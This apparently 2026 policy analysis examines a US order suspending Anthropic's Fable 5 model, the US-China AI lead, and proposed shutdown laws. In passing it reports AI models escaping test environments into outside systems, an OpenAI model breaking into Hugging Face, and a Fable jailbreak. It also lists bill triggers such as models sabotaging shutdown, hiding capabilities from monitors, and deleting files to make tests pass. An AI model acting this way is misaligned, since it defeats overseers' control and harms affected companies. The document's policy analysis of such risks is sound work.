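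For the June order, hacking ability matters more than general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), as the strongest open model. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China are more alarmed. In a November 20 report, they cite an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

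Whether the lead is five months or six or seven, a control on an American model keeps a dangerous ability scarce for about half a year, after which anyone may be able to download something similar. The chairmen say that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A half-year delay is still useful if banks and software companies spend it fixing their systems, but a shutdown would not keep the ability from China for good.

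### The gap in computing power

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated that the Huawei chips inside had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times as much computing power.

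A single site doesn't show a country's total capacity, though Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. National estimates also put the United States ahead. Wang thinks it has about seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says ten. The gap in the supply of new chips is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

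But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts their rented capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, they already rent about twelve times what Huawei has at Horinger. The Commerce Department's November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies addresses this rented capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, expects that rule, together with action against chip smuggling and distillation, to extend the American lead to nine months, though the measures are only weeks old.

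If the lead depends mainly on chips, officials can protect it without restricting American developers. Anthropic argues for this approach, calling for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Its support is unsurprising because these measures would mainly burden its rivals in China, but the computing figures support the argument.

### Copying and theft

People who want to constrain American developers argue that a lead is worth little if China can copy it. The House chairmen say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. On that view, a company helps its competitors catch up every month it sells its best model worldwide.

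AI Central's newsletter *Investor and Informant* accepts that suspending Fable 5 deprived Chinese laboratories of useful training material. The loss in June must have been small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable came back less than three weeks later. To slow distillation noticeably, officials would have to keep every strong American model away from foreign customers for months, or find the accounts used for copying. The second option is far cheaper, and developers can start without an order.

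Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief would have the model itself. Avi Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and notes that developers are not on course to withstand an attack by a determined state. In April, Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that AI developers are relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and that their business depends on giving access to enormous numbers of people.

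The risk that model weights will be stolen is probably the strongest security argument that mentions China, but it doesn't support an order like the one in June. A thief who breaks into Anthropic's servers doesn't need a customer account, so checking customers' nationality would not stop him. Taking a model off sale leaves its weights where they were. The risk of theft is a reason for the government to help developers secure their weights, or to require them to.

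### Whether customers left during the suspension

Critics of the order predicted that it would send customers to China. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) made this argument four days after the letter. Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model that same week, and its founder, Jie Tang, called the restriction of frontier models "deeply regrettable". According to AI Central, the company presented the ban as proof that foreign customers cannot rely on American models, and its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. By the end of June, Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* had reported that Microsoft and others were considering how to offer Chinese models on their platforms.

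A rising share price shows only what investors expected. The best data on what customers did during the suspension comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked its weekly traffic and found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last week of June, while Zhipu's rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The article concludes that Zhipu took most of what Anthropic lost.

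Its own figures allow a milder reading. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable came out, so part of the later fall was the end of a launch-week surge. OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about a third in June, and Anthropic's traffic was over a fifth higher in the last week of the month, with Fable offline, than in the first. GLM-5.2 was also new, good at coding and cheap, so it would have won customers in June whatever the Commerce Department did. Nobody can use this data to separate the effect of GLM-5.2's appeal from the effect of the department's action.

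Later figures show no lasting damage to Anthropic at home:

- Ramp, which issues company credit cards, found that 43.5% of American businesses paid for Anthropic's products in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*). In August the figure was 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.
- In Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which covers another card company's customers, Anthropic's share of AI spending jumped from 48% in June to 68% in July. A dip in June would fit the suspension, but a few large charges can swing these numbers.
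- Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

Ramp also found that companies buying AI for the first time were still choosing American developers. But its figures leave out customers in London or Seoul, who had more reason to worry about an order aimed at foreigners. A month after Fable returned from suspension, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic. Most customers were using models the order didn't affect, so their behaviour in June is weak evidence of what would happen if officials closed the whole company.

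### Chinese models in American companies

American companies were already adopting Chinese models before June. The House chairmen, who opened their investigation in April, found that Chinese open models are already in wide use across the economy, though much of that use is hard to track. They attributed this use to price, ease of customization and near-frontier performance.

Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, would take six months. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) adds the example of Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing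 to the Chinese developers, so surveys of spending miss much of this use. However, Ramp found that 6.1% of businesses using AI pay platforms that serve open models, some of them Chinese.

The evidence in the chairmen's report is better than the title of its announcement, which accuses China of wanting American companies "addicted" (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Airbnb runs its copies of Chinese models on servers in the United States, where Beijing cannot switch them off, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But companies still depend on China for future versions. Some new Chinese licences require large companies to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

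For a company that wants a model no government can withdraw, the best choice is currently Chinese. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, about three months further behind than China's Kimi. An order against Anthropic or OpenAI gives companies more reason to want such a model. Building a competitive American alternative, the chairmen's first recommendation, would do more to keep them from turning to Chinese models than any promise not to repeat the June order.

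### Researchers, allies and defenders

The American lead also depends on people from other countries. Wang says many researchers in American laboratories come from China, drawn by higher salaries, talented colleagues and far more computing power than they would have at home. Rozenshtein warned that if export controls kept foreign staff away from model weights, American developers would find it very hard to recruit the talent they need, which would threaten the country's lead in AI.

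How serious that would be depends on how many frontier researchers are foreign nationals, and there seems to be no good public figure. The share born abroad would overstate the problem, because the June order did not cover citizens or permanent residents. It locked Anthropic's other foreign employees out of the company's two best models for two weeks, which is too short to show whether people would leave. If one company were suspended for longer, many of them could move to OpenAI or Google without leaving California. A rule covering every American developer would give them a much stronger reason to go abroad.

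Allies objected to the June order, but there is less evidence that they have moved away from American models. An ally with doubts about Washington has few alternatives besides open models, since no other country comes close to the United States in chips or data centres.

The claim about defenders gained some support in late September and early October, when attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attackers used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Taking an American model offline would not have deprived them of that tool, and it might have slowed a bank that was using the American model to look for its own weaknesses. However, nobody has shown that a better model would have protected these banks.

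### An eighteen-day pause and a six-month halt

Suppose that one American company is the only developer ahead of China, that a suspension stops all of its progress, and that Chinese developers continue at their present speed. Each day of suspension would then shorten the American lead by a day.

| Measure of the lead | Lead before | After 18 days | After six months (180 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, December 3 (Raschka) | 93 days | 75 days ahead | 87 days behind |
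| Overall ability, 2026 average (Epoch AI) | About 120 days | 102 days ahead | 60 days behind |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | About 195 days | 177 days ahead | 15 days ahead |

Even under these harsh assumptions, an eighteen-day pause leaves most of the lead in place. The June order reduced the lead by less than that, because it stopped people from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, and OpenAI and Google kept working. The effect was probably too small to measure, so anyone who says the order endangered the lead is relying on what it might lead to, such as lost trust or repeated orders.

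A six-month halt would put the company behind Chinese developers on the two general measures, but it could do less damage to the country's lead. If the next American developer were a month behind the leader, the national lead would shrink by a month and then hold steady for the rest of the halt. Competition with China is therefore a fairly weak argument against halting one developer, but a strong argument against halting all American developers while Chinese developers continue.

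Greater computing power could shorten the recovery. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. At that rate, a developer three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. But if American research were that much faster, the lead should be growing quickly, and the estimates for 2026 do not clearly show that. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by learning from American models. In that case, halting the leader would also slow Chinese developers, and the table overstates the damage.

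By the same arithmetic, a pause can be worthwhile. Even if eighteen days offline really did shorten a 93-day lead by 18 days, the pause would be worth it, counting only the lead, if it cut the chance of losing the whole lead by about 20 percentage points. A pause might meet that test if there were a credible warning that spies were about to copy the weights and the company used the time to secure them. A pause in response to a narrow jailbreak almost certainly would not, since the jailbreak gives the user some of the model's answers but not its weights.

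Parrack thinks the United States is far enough ahead to plan a slowdown rather than resort to an emergency halt. Under his plan, developers would keep selling their models but do research at less than full speed, using the time to improve safety and protect their model weights. He points out that accidents already cause delays, and that OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release. The plan depends on the US advantage in chips, so it would fail if export controls failed.

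A long halt would be easier to defend if China agreed to slow down as well. The two governments held talks on AI in September and November 2026, but neither round is known to have produced a limit on training that each side could verify in the other's laboratories. An American official considering a halt still has to assume that Chinese developers would keep going.

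## How a written shutdown power would work

In July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to switch off an AI model. Anthropic has drafted a third version, which would leave the decision to a judge. None is law, but they are detailed enough to work out what officials could have done in June if one had been in force.

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals mainly with models that act against their makers' wishes. They introduced it the day after Sam Altman admitted that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress. It would make large developers publish safety plans and submit to outside audits.

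| Clause | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Models covered | Over $100 million of computing, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from such systems | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Trigger | An incident that has happened | A catastrophic risk that is "present or impending" |
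| Time limit | None stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Appeal to the secretary | Within 48 hours, with an answer in five days | Within 10 days, with an answer in 30 |
| Appeal to a court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | District court in Washington, but only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and ten years in prison if wilful |

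The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular accounts and shut the whole system down, or face fines of up to $2 million a day. Officials writing the rules would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity logs so investigators could find out what went wrong.

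### A harm that has happened or one that might

Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary could act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from the systems monitoring it.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
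- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill defines as a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these requires no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files to make a test pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. But the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could hardly shut down a model over a few lost files, but might order the developer to suspend an account.

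The bill does not count incidents that occur during structured testing. The CyberScoop article objects that this exempts the events that prompted the bill, since OpenAI was testing its model when it escaped. Anthropic later found three similar cases, in which Claude models undergoing cybersecurity tests got into outside companies' systems, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The exemption may be narrower than the critics fear. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that is breaking into another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could still argue during an emergency that the exemption applies.

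The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act before anything had gone wrong. It would require a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. The act would therefore cover a person using a model to make a biological weapon, whereas the Kill Switch Act mostly covers what a model does by itself.

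The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the definition requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. A model that has a real chance of helping someone build a weapon two years from now arguably presents that risk today. A secretary could use this reading to act early against a slow-moving danger, or to justify an order that most people would not call an emergency measure.

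### Forty-five days without a judge

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would begin as a provisional order, which the secretary could issue on a "preliminary determination". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the secretary decided the danger was too imminent for that, the order could take effect at once, with a written explanation.

Even a provisional order would have to describe the conduct that created the risk, state what would end the order and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left out much of this in June. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. At a hearing, the developer could see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it.

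However, the secretary could choose the hearing officer, and no court could suspend or overturn a provisional order before a final one replaced it. A company could go to court immediately to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. But the bill does not clearly preserve a claim that officials used a particular order to punish the company for its speech, the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a court might hear the claim anyway, but the company would first have to argue that it was allowed to bring it.

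The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a new jailbreak would probably count as a new fact. If testers can always find another jailbreak, as many security specialists believe, a determined secretary could often find grounds for another 45 days.

Another clause could discourage the department from developing good tests. Before making a formal finding, the secretary would have to apply any testing methods the department had published, but if it had published none, the secretary would not need a technical assessment. The bill also relies on a new under secretary for AI security, whose duties would include licensing auditors and advising on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the bill does little to set up the under secretary's office. A secretary without expert staff would have to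 rely on whoever brought the warning, as officials did at first when Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

The Kill Switch Act would give a company less information but quicker access to a judge. If the secretary did not answer an appeal within five days, the appeal would count as denied. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, and nothing in the text requires it to wait for the secretary's answer. However, an order would have no time limit and could stay in force until the secretary or a court ended it.

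### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on October 16. The draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by petitioning a federal court. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

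The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). This is close to the opposite of how the D.C. Circuit treated Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's judgement in the supply-chain case. A judge would also become the main decision-maker on technical questions that most judges have never had to consider, such as how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

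Safety advocates attacked the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. The judge could hardly ignore the harm of leaving it on sale, since the department would already have had to prove a catastrophic risk. Still, a judge with doubts would find more reasons in the text to refuse an order than to grant one.

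Critics also objected to how Anthropic's draft treats evaluators. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would have outside evaluators report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to license evaluators and check that they are independent of the industry, but the draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This objection is hard to answer because the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, whose warning might lead to it losing a product.

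Hashim argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. It would remove the powers officials now use and keep state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. He thinks its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's, but that it reads like the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Anthropic's experience in June gives the company good reason to want that protection, but also an interest in making every order difficult.

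Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz answers that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for. That is fair, because a draft from the company that asked for regulation could easily become the most that other developers will accept.

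### Whether the old powers would remain

The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. This would largely solve a problem the Atlantic Council pointed out, that a new statute would leave presidents free to use older laws.

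The phrase "on the ground" still leaves a gap. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain Anthropic's models. He could send the same letter again and say that it concerned diversion, not catastrophe. Anthropic would answer that diversion matters only because of what those users might do with the models, so the real ground was still catastrophe. A judge would have to decide which description was accurate, but the company could at least get to court quickly, and sooner than if the order had followed the new law.

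None of the three designs would have prevented Hegseth from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because he restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could use and did not rely on a catastrophic risk. To prevent such a designation, Congress would need a separate rule, perhaps in the annual defence bill, barring the Pentagon from designating an American company because it declined a contract term. That rule might have reversed the result in the D.C. Circuit, where the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term. The finding helped the government, but under the rule it would have proved Anthropic's case. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, and it would have a strong incentive to attribute its next designation to technical risks.

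### Prospects in the next Congress

LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk lists the *AI Kill Switch Act* as in committee too. Like the Remote Access Security Act, both House bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. No member has introduced Anthropic's draft.

The Senate may have been closer to an agreement. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that three senators had nearly been ready to propose a bill on the risks of advanced AI. They were John Thune, the Republican leader; Ted Cruz, another Republican; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Disagreements with Anthropic reportedly put the bill on hold. If the report is right, Anthropic, which has asked for a statute, was helping to delay one. It is unclear from the report whether the company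 was resisting strict rules or objecting to weak ones.

The FRONTIER Act seems the most likely starting point for a new bill. It has sponsors from both parties, and Anthropic's draft already uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage. Its exclusivity clause may be the hardest part to keep, because a president would have to sign a bill limiting his use of other laws, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto.

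### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

CSIS found that American state bills and foreign laws increasingly require the same things of developers, including safety plans, public disclosure and risk assessments. Fewer governments have a specific power to take a general-purpose model off the market, and the European Union's is the clearest.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally have to give the developer at least ten working days to respond first, although it can act sooner in urgent cases. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding instead of removing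 the model. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June have no comparable legal form. The Commission gained these enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026, and is not known to have used them to remove a model.

European officials have already caused a leading AI product to go offline under a different law. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then published the changes the company had to make. The service came back after about four weeks. That was longer than the June order lasted, but OpenAI and its customers knew what would end the ban. In January 2025, the authority also ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

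Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 concerns who acquires a company or technology, not whether a product is safe. A minister can review, block or undo a purchase, and buyers must report many deals in advance in seventeen sensitive areas, including AI. The Act also covers licences, and in 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A minister might use the same power to stop a British developer from licensing its model weights to a foreign buyer, but could not use it to close a service because of a jailbreak. There is no well-known case of the government using the Act to block the transfer of a frontier model.

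China's rules give officials much wider control. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. They can also arrange for technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. No leading Chinese developer is known to have had its main model suspended under the 2023 measures. Registration may make suspension less necessary, because regulators can demand changes before a service opens.

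### The June order under each law

Suppose each of these laws had been in force on June 12, with the same facts and the same officials.

| Law | Could officials have stopped Fable 5? | How soon? | Who could have reviewed the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The same day, if an incident had occurred | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the risk was large enough | The same day | The Commerce Department, with no court before a final order |
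| Anthropic's draft | Only if a judge agreed | After the judge ruled | A federal judge, in advance |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but only in the EU | After about two weeks, or sooner if urgent | The EU's courts |
| UK investment law | No, since nobody was acquiring the company or its weights | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| China's measures | Yes, for a service in China | No waiting period in a serious case | A higher authority or a Chinese court |

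The Kill Switch Act fits the June facts badly because officials were worried about people misusing Fable, not about Fable acting by itself. A government lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. But Amazon's researchers found the weakness through structured testing, which does not count under the Act. The government would have needed proof that somebody, such as the China-linked group it suspected, had used the jailbreak outside testing. If the secretary had given an order anyway, the D.C. Circuit might not have acted before June 30. In the Pentagon case, the court took about a month after Anthropic sued just to decide whether to suspend the exclusion.

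Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had a much stronger legal basis for stopping Fable on June 12. He would not have needed to argue that using a model online is an export. He could have covered American users openly, or limited the order to certain customers or uses and left defenders with access. Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix.

Anthropic's best argument would have been that the model gave attackers nothing new, because the bill counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help is "not publicly available". David Sacks could have been a useful witness for the company. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* reports that, about five weeks before the June 2 executive order, Sacks had described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as similar in capability to Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. The government could have pointed to another clause, which excludes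 public information only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model". On that reading, Anthropic could not defend itself by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. The bill should settle this, because comparisons between models were central to the June dispute.

Nobody outside the government would have decided who was right. A provisional order could have lasted until July 27. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday, June 15, the department would have had until July 15 to rule. Lutnick withdrew the actual order on June 30, so Anthropic would still have had to repair the model and negotiate before any judge could examine the evidence. It would have negotiated from a better position, because it would have had a written list of conditions and the government would have had to produce its evidence at the hearing. Lutnick would also have had to publish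 his reasons for lifting the order, unless he let it lapse instead.

Anthropic's draft would have changed the outcome most. Unless Anthropic agreed to withdraw Fable, it would have stayed on sale while Commerce prepared its case. A judge who moved as fast as Judge Rita Lin did in March would have ruled on the petition on June 29, when Anthropic's new classifier was probably almost ready. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but a judge who must decide a disputed technical question without deferring to officials has good reason to take longer. If the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic says, keeping Fable on sale would have spared customers a pointless outage. But if the jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, attackers would have had more than two extra weeks to use them.

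Writing a shutdown power into law doesn't necessarily reduce officials' discretion. The FRONTIER Act would limit their discretion over how they explain an order, how long it lasts and which law they use. But for the first 45 days, it would let them decide whether the danger was real, and it would give them a clearer power to act on that decision. Anthropic's draft would take that decision away from them, but it would make the process slower.

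A shutdown law could borrow a compromise from American surveillance law. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar shutdown law would have let Lutnick act on June 12 and required him to take his evidence to a judge by June 19. The judge could have read secret intelligence in private and appointed a technical expert. Officials could still respond within hours, and a company would not spend weeks making concessions before anyone independent had reviewed the case.

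Even that law would do little about requests that officials make without issuing an order. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause covers "any action" whose purpose or effect is to limit a model's deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might include a request like the one OpenAI received in June to restrict GPT-5.6. The clause would make such a request unenforceable, but the June request already was, so OpenAI would have gained only the right to sue, which it had good reasons not to use.
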